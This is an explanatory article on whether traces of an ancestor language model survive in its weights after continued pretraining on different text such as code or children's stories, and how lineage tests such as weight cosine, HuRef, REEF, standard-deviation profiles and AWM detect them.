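# Do traces of an ancestor model survive in neural network weights after continued pretraining on very different text?

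## What does it mean for weights to carry a trace of an ancestor?

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It computes those probabilities by passing the text through a long chain of multiplications, and the fixed numbers in that chain are the model's weights. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family has about seven billion weights. Someone who has a model's weights and the short program that runs them has a complete copy of the model.

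Before training, a random number generator sets the network's weights. The generator starts from a number called the initialization seed, which determines the starting weights, so networks with different seeds start with unrelated weights. During pretraining, the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable.

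Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an already pretrained model on a large new corpus. The usual example is Code Llama. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started with the weights of Llama 2 and trained most sizes of the model on 500 billion more tokens, 85% of them source code. Llama 2 is the ancestor and Code Llama the descendant. Meta published this relationship, but could someone with only the two sets of weights tell that one came from the other?

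Developers download open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can inspect), retrain, compress or merge them, and release the results under new names, often with poor records of where they came from. Some of the original models have licences that restrict what others may do with them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used the weights of Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, to confirm that it derived from Llama 2.

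### Inherited weights, similar outputs, shared data

In this literature, lineage means descent through inherited weights only. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, count two models as related when both inherit from a common weight ancestor. Their score is symmetric, so it can establish a shared origin but not which model came first, which requires release dates or other records. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, borrow the term "homology" from biology. They count two models pretrained from the same random initialization as related, although neither is the other's parent, but not two models pretrained from different initializations, no matter how much training data they share.

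Zhu and colleagues state the same definition statistically. They write each finished model as θ = A(θ⁰), where θ⁰ is the set of starting weights and A is everything that happened afterwards: the data, the order of the batches, and the random choices made during training. They treat only θ⁰ as random. If two models have independent starting weights, the finished models are also independent, even if A was identical for both.

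This sense of ancestry is narrower than the everyday sense of one model being "based on" another. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A student that starts from fresh random weights may pick up much of the teacher's behaviour, but it is not a descendant. Thakur and Khoury tried this with small models. Distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher's top prediction by 1.4 percentage points, while the lineage score stayed at about 0.002. Independently trained models averaged 0.003, and the lowest-scoring true descendant in the same benchmark scored 0.855. Because the rise in agreement was modest, this is a fairly weak test of whether imitation can raise the lineage score.

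Outputs can also make related models look unrelated. Zhu and colleagues measured how far several models' next-token probabilities diverge from those of Llama 2. Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, diverged more than the original Llama or Amber, two models trained independently of Llama 2.

Models trained on the same data can produce recognizably similar text without sharing any weights. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports a classifier that learned to tell several web corpora apart and could then often identify the corpus a model was trained on from text the model had generated. But shared data does not make the weights converge. Zhu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models of the same design on the same dataset, with different initial weights and a different data order, and compared them at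 four points up to 18 billion tokens. They found no sign of a relation beyond what chance would produce. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that models trained on exactly the same data can still be distinguished by the text they generate, in some cases when only the random seed differed.

### Web pages, children's stories and code

Continued pretraining usually brings a domain shift, a change in the kind of text the model trains on. Three corpora are the main reference points for how large the shift can be.

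OpenWebText is ordinary English from the web. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019), the dataset's makers collected links posted on the forum site Reddit, downloaded the pages, and removed non-English text, near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens. That left 8,013,769 documents, or 38 GB. The sample on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, opens with a CNN report on a field hospital in Haiti, a news story about a primary election in Missouri, an angry opinion column and a review of a Korean pop concert in Newark. The vocabulary has no real limit because new names and figures appear on every page, and the documents share no common structure.

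TinyStories is synthetic and deliberately narrow. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. To vary the stories, they drew a random verb, noun and adjective for each one from a list of about 1,500 basic words, and sometimes also asked for a feature such as a plot twist or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl called Lily who decorates her room until a storm brings the roof down. Even so, *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that 59% of the stories contain the phrase "Once upon a time". Though narrow, the dataset uses English grammar, and most of its words are also common on web pages.

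*The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 3.1 terabytes of source code from the code-hosting site GitHub. It covers 30 programming languages and includes only files under licences that put few limits on reuse. The largest languages by size are HTML (746 GB), JavaScript (486 GB) and Java (271 GB). The dataset has since grown, and the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists 358 languages for version 1 and more than 600 for version 2.

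Code differs from English in its vocabulary, grammar and predictability. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) divides the vocabulary of code into a small fixed set of keywords ("for", "if", "public"), operators and punctuation marks, which carry the structure, and an unlimited set of names that programmers invent, such as "registeredStudent". The English sentence "They saw the building with a telescope" has two readings, but the designers of programming languages rule out that kind of ambiguity so that a compiler can parse the text. Code is also more repetitive and easier to predict than English. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that this held for Java even after they allowed for its stricter grammar, and they suspect that programmers stick to familiar patterns because code is hard to read and write.

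Moving from OpenWebText to TinyStories shrinks the vocabulary and the range of subjects but keeps the language, while moving to The Stack replaces much of the vocabulary and most of the grammar. Some English remains, because The Stack includes 165 GB of Markdown, a format that people use largely for documentation, and programs contain comments in plain English.

The word "shift" describes the kind of text, which is separate from the amount of training. A developer can train a model briefly on very unfamiliar text or for trillions of tokens on familiar text. Code Llama was trained on a large amount of very different text, so its case alone cannot show whether the kind of text or the amount of training moved the weights.

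### From a score to a verdict

Every test of lineage starts with a score, a number computed from two models that should be higher when they are related. Methods differ in whether they compare the raw weights, combinations of weight matrices, or the network's internal activity on some input. A score means little without scores from unrelated models to compare it with, so researchers run the same comparison on unrelated controls, which are models of independent origin. These controls should be similar in type to the suspected ancestor. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends other general-purpose models as controls when the suspected ancestor is a general-purpose model. The spread of scores expected from unrelated pairs is called the null distribution.

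An invented example shows why this matters. Someone trains a model much further on new text and then scores the result against its ancestor: 0.12. Nine unrelated models of the same design, scored against the same ancestor, get

0.020, 0.022, 0.023, 0.024, 0.025, 0.026, 0.027, 0.028 and 0.030.

If models must score above 0.8 to count as related, the descendant falls far short. Yet its score is four times that of the best control, and that difference needs an explanation. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *SeedPrints*. They applied a 0.8 cutoff from earlier work to one existing method and recorded a miss for a true descendant that scored 0.123, while the control scored 0.026.

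One way to decide whether models are related is to set a threshold based on the control scores. Thakur and Khoury use the highest control score, which would be 0.030 in the example, and call anything above it related.

The other way is to compute a p-value, the probability of a score at least this extreme if the models were unrelated. If the suspect were just one more unrelated model, each of the n + 1 scores would be equally likely to be the highest, so the suspect would score highest with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 for nine controls. That is a weak result for such a wide gap because there are so few controls, and reaching 0.01 would take 99. Thakur and Khoury used seven controls in their study of Llama 2, so their p-value could not go below 0.125, even though Code Llama scored 0.336 and every control scored close to zero. The controls also have to be independent of one another,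 so five fine-tuned versions of the same unrelated model don't count as five controls.

Independent models of the right design are scarce, so Zhu and colleagues manufacture their comparisons. The neurons within a layer can stand in any order without changing what the network computes, and ordinary training treats every order alike. A copy of the first model with its neurons reshuffled is therefore just as probable, before anyone looks at the second model, as the original. They score T reshuffled copies against the second model, and the p-value is in essence

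p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the original) / (T + 1).

If the models are unrelated, the original order is no more likely to match than a random shuffle, so p can fall anywhere between its floor and 1. If they are related, the original order matches the relative's, and shuffling destroys the match. The floor is now 1/(T + 1), or 0.01 for 99 copies, and lowering it with more copies takes only computing time. Zhu and colleagues also built scores with a null distribution that they could calculate in advance, which removes this floor.

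A Z-score measures how many standard deviations a pair's score lies from the mean score of unrelated pairs. The nine controls have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.0031, so the descendant's Z-score is (0.12 − 0.025) / 0.0031, or roughly 30. Converting this to a probability would require assuming the shape of the null distribution's far tail, and nine scores give almost no information about that shape.

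AUC evaluates a method over a set of pairs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. In the example, the one related pair scores higher than all nine controls, so the AUC is 1.0. If a second descendant, trained for much longer, scores 0.0245, it beats only four of the nine controls. The two descendants then win 13 of 18 comparisons, and the AUC drops to 0.72. Real benchmarks are larger, and *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, which allows 5,400 such comparisons.

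AUC does not depend on the choice of cutoff. The first ten scores in the example give a perfect AUC of 1.0, yet the 0.8 rule still misclassifies the only descendant. A high published AUC shows that a good cutoff existed for that benchmark. It does not show that the same cutoff works for a model retrained far more heavily.

### Two senses of "erased"

When someone claims that further training erased an ancestor's trace, they may mean that the signal has become small, as with the descendant that scores 0.12 on a scale where an exact copy scores 1. Or they may mean that nobody can distinguish the signal from chance, as with the second descendant, whose score of 0.0245 falls in the middle of the scores for unrelated models.

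A signal can be tiny and still detectable. Tong and colleagues fed 10,000 random token sequences to an untrained model and to later checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from its training, and compared which tokens each version favoured. The correlation was about 0.006, but it stayed above the random baseline. By contrast, a score of 0.95 is no evidence of ancestry if unrelated models also score 0.95.

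A p-value is a poor measure of how much of the ancestor remains, because with enough measurements even a very weak correlation produces a tiny p-value. Tong and colleagues warn against reading 10⁻²⁶⁰ as stronger evidence than 10⁻²⁰. Whether a trace is detectable also depends on the score and controls used. One method may clearly identify a descendant that another cannot distinguish from an unrelated model, so a single failed test does not rule out a trace in the weights.

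## Why would further training leave any trace of the starting weights?

Each step of further training adds a small change to the model's existing weights, so a descendant's weights are its ancestor's weights plus the sum of those changes. How much of the ancestor remains detectable depends on the size and direction of that sum, and on whether anything shrinks the original weights during training.

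### The geometry of a change

Write all of a model's weights as one long list and treat the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. Call the ancestor's arrow w and the total change Δ. Suppose that Δ lies at right angles to w and is r times as long. The dot product of w with the descendant, w + Δ, is then just |w|², because a change at right angles adds nothing to it. By Pythagoras, the descendant's length is |w|√(1 + r²). The weight cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths:

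cos = |w|² / (|w| · |w|√(1 + r²)) = 1 / √(1 + r²).

The cosine falls slowly. Weights that have moved a distance equal to their original length (r = 1) still have a cosine of 0.707 with their starting point.

The right angle is a reasonable assumption because, in a space with millions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Zhang and Goldstein showed this by adding random noise to the embedding matrix (the table that holds one row of numbers for each token) of two models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B. They used noise at 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 times the typical size of the matrix's entries and measured the cosine between the noisy and original matrices. They also tested the noisy models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

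| Size of change, r | 1/√(1 + r²) | Measured cosine, both models | MMLU, Qwen3-0.6B-Base | MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 49.7% | 53.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 40.0% | 51.3% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 27.1% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 25.7% | 24.9% |

The formula matches the measured cosine to three decimals. This confirms the geometry but is little evidence about training, because random noise is perpendicular to the weights almost by construction. The exam scores show that someone who adds noise to hide a model's origin will ruin the model long before the cosine approaches zero.

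A cosine of 0.316 is far larger than chance would produce. The cosine of two independent random vectors with N entries has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√N. For seven billion weights, that standard deviation is 0.000012, so 0.316 is more than 26,000 standard deviations above zero. To bring the cosine down to 0.00002, training would have to move the weight vector about 50,000 times its original length.

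Unrelated models can have more similar weights than random vectors would, which limits how far the calculation can be trusted. Thakur and Khoury report a raw weight cosine of 0.089 between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 between Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, although neither pair shares an ancestor. By the formula, a descendant's cosine with its ancestor falls to 0.158 once its weights have moved about six times their original length. Beyond roughly that point, the raw cosine alone can't reliably distinguish a descendant from an unrelated model, even though it is still thousands of standard deviations from what random vectors would give.

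### How far the weights travel

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured these distances in public models, mainly Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from the middle of training. Between the end of the main pretraining stage and the finished base model, the measured stretch most like continued pretraining, the weights moved 0.37 times their final length. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers, moved them 0.15 to 0.16 times their length, and reinforcement learning and preference tuning moved them about a thousandth of it. If the changes were at right angles to the starting weights, the cosines between the weights before and after would be about 0.93 for the pretraining stretch, 0.99 for supervised fine-tuning, and indistinguishable from 1 for reinforcement learning and preference tuning.

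Over shorter stretches of training, distance also grows much more slowly than the number of steps. In the main pretraining stage, Olmo's weights moved 0.073 of their length over the last 10,814 steps and 0.156 over the last 100,814. The longer stretch had nine times as many steps but covered only about twice the distance. A random walk would have covered three times the distance, so later steps must partly undo earlier ones. Over stretches longer than 400,000 steps, distance grew roughly in proportion to the steps, because these stretches reach back to the early part of the run, when each step was larger. Over the last million steps, the weights moved 0.92 times their final length.

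Shiromani did not measure the angle between this movement and the starting weights, but did compare small moves along the direction the weights had travelled in 30,000 to a million steps with random moves of the same size. On ordinary prose, both changed the model's predictions by about the same amount. This is consistent with late training being mostly jitter, which would be nearly perpendicular to the starting weights. On mathematics and code, moves along the direction of training sometimes had up to 25 times the effect of random ones, so there is some systematic drift as well.

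After long pretraining, the remaining trace is a slight resemblance to the ancestor spread across all the weights, not a set of weights that never moved. In the released Olmo models, reinforcement learning and preference tuning left 53–79% of the stored weights exactly unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning left only about 1% and the late stretches of pretraining left almost none.

A different explanation for lasting resemblance is that descendants stay in the ancestor's loss basin, a region of weight space where the loss (the error that training reduces) is low throughout. The usual check is to average two models' weights in varying proportions and see whether the loss stays low along the whole line between them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint on different tasks and found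 that this need not hold. The copies were still close in another sense. At each layer, the internal activity of the averaged model was approximately the average of the two models' activity:

f(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αf(θ₁) + (1 − α)f(θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and α is the mixing proportion.

So a change of task can break the low-loss path between two models even when they remain closely related internally. These were fine-tuning experiments, some on small image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues link the effect partly to how close the two sets of weights are. The effect may not extend to a model that has trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code. Low-loss paths are also poor evidence of ancestry, because earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite found them between independently trained networks after the neurons were reordered to match.

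### Directions in which training does not push

Zhang and Goldstein point out that some directions in weight space should be protected from change, because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. The argument from distance does not account for this, since it treats all directions alike.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, 3 and 4, and its loss depends only on the length of the arrow (3, 4). Turning the arrow doesn't change the loss, so the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, lies along the arrow. Ordinary gradient descent steps against the gradient, so it shrinks or stretches both weights by the same factor, say to 2.4 and 3.2. However long this training goes on, it can change the arrow's length but not its angle, which still comes from the starting weights.

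In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the counterpart of the angle is the orientation of the residual stream. The residual stream is the list of numbers, one per channel, that every layer reads from and adds to. Rotating the channels among themselves, and applying the matching rotation to every matrix that reads or writes them, leaves the outputs of an idealized transformer unchanged. With 4,096 channels, such a rotation has more than eight million independent angles. Random initialization sets them all, and changing them in this way would not lower the loss. Zhang and Goldstein conclude that a descendant should keep its ancestor's orientation, while two independently initialized models should have unrelated ones.

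Whether it does depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the argument holds exactly, at infinite numerical precision, for plain stochastic gradient descent, its versions with momentum, Muon and Adam-mini. AdamW, which most developers use, is not among them. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. In the toy model, its first step would change both weights by the same amount, for example from (3, 4) to (2, 3). This changes the angle from 53 to 56 degrees, even though turning does nothing to reduce the loss.

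This argument has two further problems. First, Thakur and Khoury note that Llama and Mistral multiply each channel by its own learned scale, so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the function. The symmetry is therefore only approximate in those models, whatever the optimizer. Second, even in the ideal case, weights that are not pushed along the flat directions at any one step may still end up rotated after many steps. A falling cat has no angular momentum but turns itself over by changing shape, and the equations for rotating a large weight matrix have the same form. The weaker claim that does hold is that, with a symmetric optimizer, rotating the starting weights rotates the finished weights in the same way, so models do not all drift towards one preferred orientation.

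For most real models, then, the support is empirical. Zhang and Goldstein argue that AdamW mostly follows the gradient and so should move the weights little along the flat directions, and they report strong matches after trillions of additional tokens of AdamW training. Those matches are good evidence that the orientation lasts, but they don't show that symmetry is the reason, since the orientation would also survive if training moved the weights only a short distance.

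### Weight decay and the restarted learning rate

So far nothing has removed the original weights. Weight decay does. It is a standard part of AdamW that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write the step as

new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × (scaled gradient),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the decay setting, typically 0.1 for language models. After many steps the share of the starting weights that remains is the product of all the factors (1 − ηλ), or approximately

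(1 − average η × λ)^(number of steps).

For example, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes continued pretraining with a maximum learning rate of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003. On a smooth (cosine) schedule between the two, the average is about 0.000165. With λ = 0.1, an average step multiplies the old weights by 0.9999835. If each step uses four million tokens, training on 100 billion tokens takes 25,000 steps and leaves 66% of the original contribution. After 500 billion tokens, or 125,000 steps, 13% is left, and after two trillion tokens, 0.03% is left.

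The learning rate matters so much here because developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining and raise it again when they continue on new text. A model that finished at 0.00003 and restarts at 0.0003 takes steps ten times as large. If the rate had stayed at 0.00003, the same 125,000 steps would have left 69% of the original contribution instead of 13%. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes the weights as a moving average of past updates in which old contributions fade exponentially. The fading time is roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. That is 33,000 steps at the higher rate and 333,000 at the lower.

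A higher learning rate also directly increases how far the weights move. *MuonGS* (2026) analyses this for the Muon optimizer by dividing the learning rate by the length of the weights at each step and adding up the results. When each update has a limited size, that sum limits how far the weights can move relative to their length. In the example above, restarting the learning rate raises the sum of learning rates to 5.5 times what it would have been if the rate had stayed at its minimum. Actual movement rises by less because the steps partly cancel. In Shiromani's measurements of another open model, Pythia-1.4B, the weights moved by 0.027 of their length over a thousand steps in the middle of the schedule, and by 0.012 over the last thousand, when the rate was lower.

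The ancestor's trace fades because training adds new updates while weight decay shrinks the inherited weights. If decay multiplied every weight by 0.13 and nothing else happened, the cosine between the old and new weights would still be exactly 1. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on the training of a one-billion-parameter model, shows decay and new updates coming into balance. In its logs, the query and key matrices, which are part of the attention mechanism, grow until about 120–180 billion tokens and then level off as decay offsets the gradient. If a descendant's weights keep their overall length while the inherited part shrinks to 13% of its original length, and everything new is at right angles to the old, the cosine should also be about 0.13.

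Weight decay can also have a delayed effect, because it shrinks the weights, and a step of fixed size then changes them by a larger proportion. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), decay early in a run of a 1.4-billion-parameter model cut the weights' lengths to 12–16% of what they would have been without it. At the end of the run, well after the decay had stopped, the weights were still only 60–66% as long as they would have been. Steps stayed larger relative to the weights for the rest of training, though by less than the difference in length alone would predict.

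The formula probably overstates how thoroughly weight decay removes the ancestor's influence. Bergsma and colleagues were writing about random initial weights, and they note that their moving-average view ignores how updates depend on the current weights. This omission is serious when the ancestor has already learned something. If decay shrinks a useful weight, the loss rises and the gradient pushes the weight back up. The original contribution still fades as the formula describes, but the updates that replace it point in the same direction.

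Zhang and Goldstein replaced the embedding matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a matrix of zeros for a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, their matrix-alignment test found no significant match between the old and new embeddings. By 3.3 billion it matched 828 of the 896 channels to their old positions, and by 4.8 billion it matched all of them. The other layers still used each channel as before, so the new embeddings had to fit the old arrangement. Training can therefore restore an ancestor's layout in a matrix that keeps none of its original numbers, as long as enough of the surrounding network survives. The model was trained on general web text, so the experiment doesn't show how well this works when the subject matter also changes.

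### Structure that training builds in every model

Not everything that two models have in common comes from an ancestor. Language models consist of residual blocks, which compute a correction and add it to their input, so that x becomes x + F(x). The route that carries x past the computation unchanged is the skip connection. In a simple block, F starts with a matrix W_in and ends with a matrix W_out. The product M = W_out W_in maps the channels back onto themselves, and in trained networks its diagonal is unusually strong. Part of M looks like a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A simple measure of this is

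s = |trace of M| / ‖M‖,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖M‖ is the overall size of the matrix.

Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, found this while solving a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had shuffled the layers of a 48-block network and asked people to put them back in order. When Park multiplied an input matrix by its true partner, s was between 1.76 and 3.28. For wrong partners, it never exceeded 0.58. Park also trained a new network of the same design on the same data and saw the same diagonal pattern, although the two networks shared no weights.

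Thakur and Khoury found the pattern in six families of language models and also in vision and speech models. It does not indicate a model's ancestry. When they used it alone as a lineage test, the AUC was 0.417, slightly worse than guessing.

Researchers do not yet agree on why the trace of M is negative. Park's explanation assumes that training keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through a block. If a block preserves lengths on average, its correction must partly cancel its input, and with neurons active about half the time, this makes the trace negative. Thakur and Khoury tested the assumption in GPT-2 models of four sizes. By their measure, trained blocks were 5 to 12 times further from preserving lengths uniformly than untrained ones. They also started some networks from weights that satisfied Park's condition exactly, and the pattern appeared only after training.

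They propose a different cause. The gradient for W_out depends on what W_in produces, and the gradient for W_in reaches it through W_out, so the two matrices receive correlated updates. With a skip connection, those updates only have to learn a correction to the identity, and small coordinated changes could build up along the diagonal. Several of their experiments bear on this:

- In a 24-layer network, s identified the right partner for every block. After they removed the skip connections and trained to a similar loss, it did so for 3%, which is about chance.
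- Shuffling the gradients for W_out between blocks during training lowered the final score by 68%.
- Individual updates showed little diagonal structure at any point in training, yet the score for the weights climbed steadily, as it would if small correlated changes were accumulating.
- Adding artificial diagonal updates, with no training at all, also produced the pattern.

The first result is the strongest, and it is good evidence that the skip connection is necessary. The gradient-shuffling experiment supports the idea of coupling within a block but leaves about a third of the score unexplained. The artificial updates are weak evidence, since adding diagonal changes to a matrix is bound to strengthen its diagonal. Thakur and Khoury themselves call the account plausible and say they have not proved it.

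A lineage test must remove the effect, but this doesn't require knowing its cause. Thakur and Khoury subtract the identity part from each product and compare the remainders, which they call centered residual signatures. Among independently trained small GPT-2 models, this lowered the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015.

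## What do the tests read in the weights?

Lineage tests differ in which parts of a network they compare and which kinds of change they ignore. Both choices affect whether a test can recognize a descendant after long training on new text.

A transformer starts with an embedding table, whose columns are the channels of the residual stream, followed by a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part's query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, and its value and output matrices determine what information passes between them. The feed-forward part's input matrix maps the channels to a larger set of neurons, and its output matrix maps the neurons' activity back to the channels.

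Anyone can rearrange these matrices without changing the model's outputs, for example by reordering the neurons. Ordinary training does not do this, but someone hiding a model's origin might, so most of the tests include some protection against it. Stronger protection means disregarding more differences between the matrices, which leaves less to compare.

### Weight cosine and HuRef

The simplest test is the weight cosine, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) called parameter cosine similarity (PCS) in *HuRef*. They found that models fine-tuned from LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, kept a high cosine with the original LLaMA, while independently trained models had a cosine of almost zero.

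To test whether training could remove the resemblance, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA with a penalty on the cosine similarity between its weights and the original ones. The model's performance deteriorated quickly as the similarity fell. This is decent evidence that a thief can't easily push the weights away from the original without harming the model. It is weaker evidence about continued pretraining, where the weights can gradually move a long way while training keeps correcting any damage.

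The weight cosine offers no protection against rearrangement. Leaving out constant terms, a simple feed-forward part computes

Y = σ(XW₁)W₂,

where X is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the input and output matrices, and σ is a simple function applied to each neuron. Reordering the neurons replaces W₁ with W₁P and W₂ with PᵀW₂, where P is a permutation matrix (a grid of zeros with a single one in each row and column). The two changes cancel, so Y stays the same, but the individual weights no longer line up with the original's. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the feed-forward neurons in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The weight cosine with the base model fell by between 0.934 and 0.993, which removed nearly all of it.

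HuRef's second measure, invariant-term similarity (ICS), solves this by multiplying matrices together so that the rearrangements cancel. In a simple attention layer, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product. Someone can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix C and undo it in W_K, or reorder the channels of the embeddings X and make the matching change in both matrices. Putting the embeddings on either side of the product removes both disguises:

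(XP)(PᵀW_Q C)(C⁻¹W_KᵀP)(PᵀXᵀ) = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ.

HuRef builds a second term from the value and output matrices and a third from the feed-forward matrices. ICS is the cosine similarity between two models' terms. Because publishing the terms would reveal information about a private model, HuRef also converts them into pictures of dogs, and models that share a base get similar dogs. In a test, 72 people judged these pictures with 94.74% accuracy.

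Multiplication also compounds the effects of training. If each matrix still has a cosine of 0.7 with its original, and the changes are random and independent, the product of two matrices has a cosine of about 0.7², or 0.49, with the original product. For the term above, which has four factors, the cosine is about 0.7⁴, or 0.24. Real changes are not random, so these figures are rough, but ICS should fade faster than the weight cosine during long training. It does lose almost all of its signal in some of the most heavily retrained public models.

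### REEF and the comparison of activity

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal activity of two networks as they process the same text. It runs 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, through both models and records the activity, mostly at layer 18. For Llama 2 7B, this gives a table with 200 rows, one per sample, and 4,096 columns, one per channel.

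They compared the tables using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA first calculates how similar the activity is for every pair of samples, which gives a 200 × 200 grid. It then measures how well the two grids agree:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y)).

Here X and Y are the two activity tables. HSIC centres the two grids, multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and scales the sum by a constant. The grids describe relations between samples, so their size does not depend on the number of channels, and REEF can compare a model with a narrower version made by removing channels. Reordering or rotating the channels, or multiplying all the activity by a constant, does not change CKA.

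At layer 18, Llama 2's descendants had an average CKA of 0.9973 with Llama 2, while unrelated models averaged 0.2223. Other researchers found that REEF separated related from unrelated models less clearly. *AWM* reports an AUC of 0.778, Zhang and Goldstein report 0.896 on a different benchmark, and *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports 0.951 on a third. On the third benchmark, REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of 22 models and among the top three for 21. Scores for related and unrelated models probably overlap because two good language models may both treat similar questions as similar, whether or not they share weights.

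A REEF score also depends on the text used for the comparison. If training on code changes how a model represents English questions, its score should fall even if its weights still resemble the ancestor's. Further training on English stories should lower the score less. So a lower REEF score after a domain shift doesn't show that the weights have lost the ancestor's trace.

### The standard-deviation profile

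Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, reduced each attention matrix to a single number, the standard deviation of its entries. In a model with L layers, this gives four lists of L numbers, one each for the query, key, value and output matrices. They normalized each list to mean zero and standard deviation one, then correlated matching lists from two models. If one model had more layers, they stretched the shorter list by interpolation.

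For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the test reduces the attention matrices to 128 numbers. Reordering a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change these numbers, and rotating the matrix barely changes them because its entries average close to zero. Uniform weight decay doesn't change them either, because normalization removes any common factor. They should change only when training makes some layers grow or shrink relative to others.

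A developer can easily disguise the query profile, however. Doubling every entry of a layer's query matrix and halving every entry of its key matrix leaves the product of the two unchanged. Zhang and Goldstein list this rescaling among the changes that don't affect a model's outputs. A developer could give the profile almost any shape by choosing a different factor for each layer.

Unrelated models also tend to have similar profiles. Across twelve models, Yoon and colleagues found that most correlations between different models were between 0.3 and 0.7, while those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Two profiles that both rise smoothly through the layers will correlate well whatever their origin. The correlation that attracted attention, between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, was 0.927. Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of building its model from Qwen's, but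 Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu's origin as unclear.

Yoon and colleagues also do not guarantee the method for models below one billion parameters, partly because smaller matrices give noisier standard deviations. Small models tend to have fewer layers as well, and a strong correlation across 12 layers is much more likely to occur by chance than an equally strong one across 48. These problems limit the profile's use in controlled experiments, which usually involve small networks.

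### AWM

The *AWM* test comes from Zeng et al., a group led by the first author of HuRef. It looks for rearrangements, undoes them, and then compares the query and key matrices. The steps are:

1. Keep only the embedding rows for tokens that appear in both models' vocabularies.
2. Calculate the cosine between every column of one embedding table and every column of the other. Each column is one channel.
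3. Pair the channels one to one so that the sum of the absolute cosines is as large as possible, and note which pairs have a negative cosine.
4. Apply this order, and the sign flips, to the first model's query and key matrices.
5. Compare the matching matrices in each layer with an unbiased version of CKA, and average the absolute results over all layers.

Step 3 uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Suppose the ancestor's first channel has a similarity of 0.9 with the descendant's first channel and 0.8 with its second, while the ancestor's second channel has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Matching the most similar pair first leaves the two second channels to be paired with each other, for a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs each model's first channel with the other's second, for a total of 0.8 + 0.85 =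 1.65.

Zeng et al. look for reordering and sign flips because most transformers normalize the channels before each layer and multiply each channel by its own learned scale. They show that reordering, sign flips and a common scaling factor can pass through this step if someone adjusts the learned scales to match. Most other changes to the embeddings would alter the outputs.

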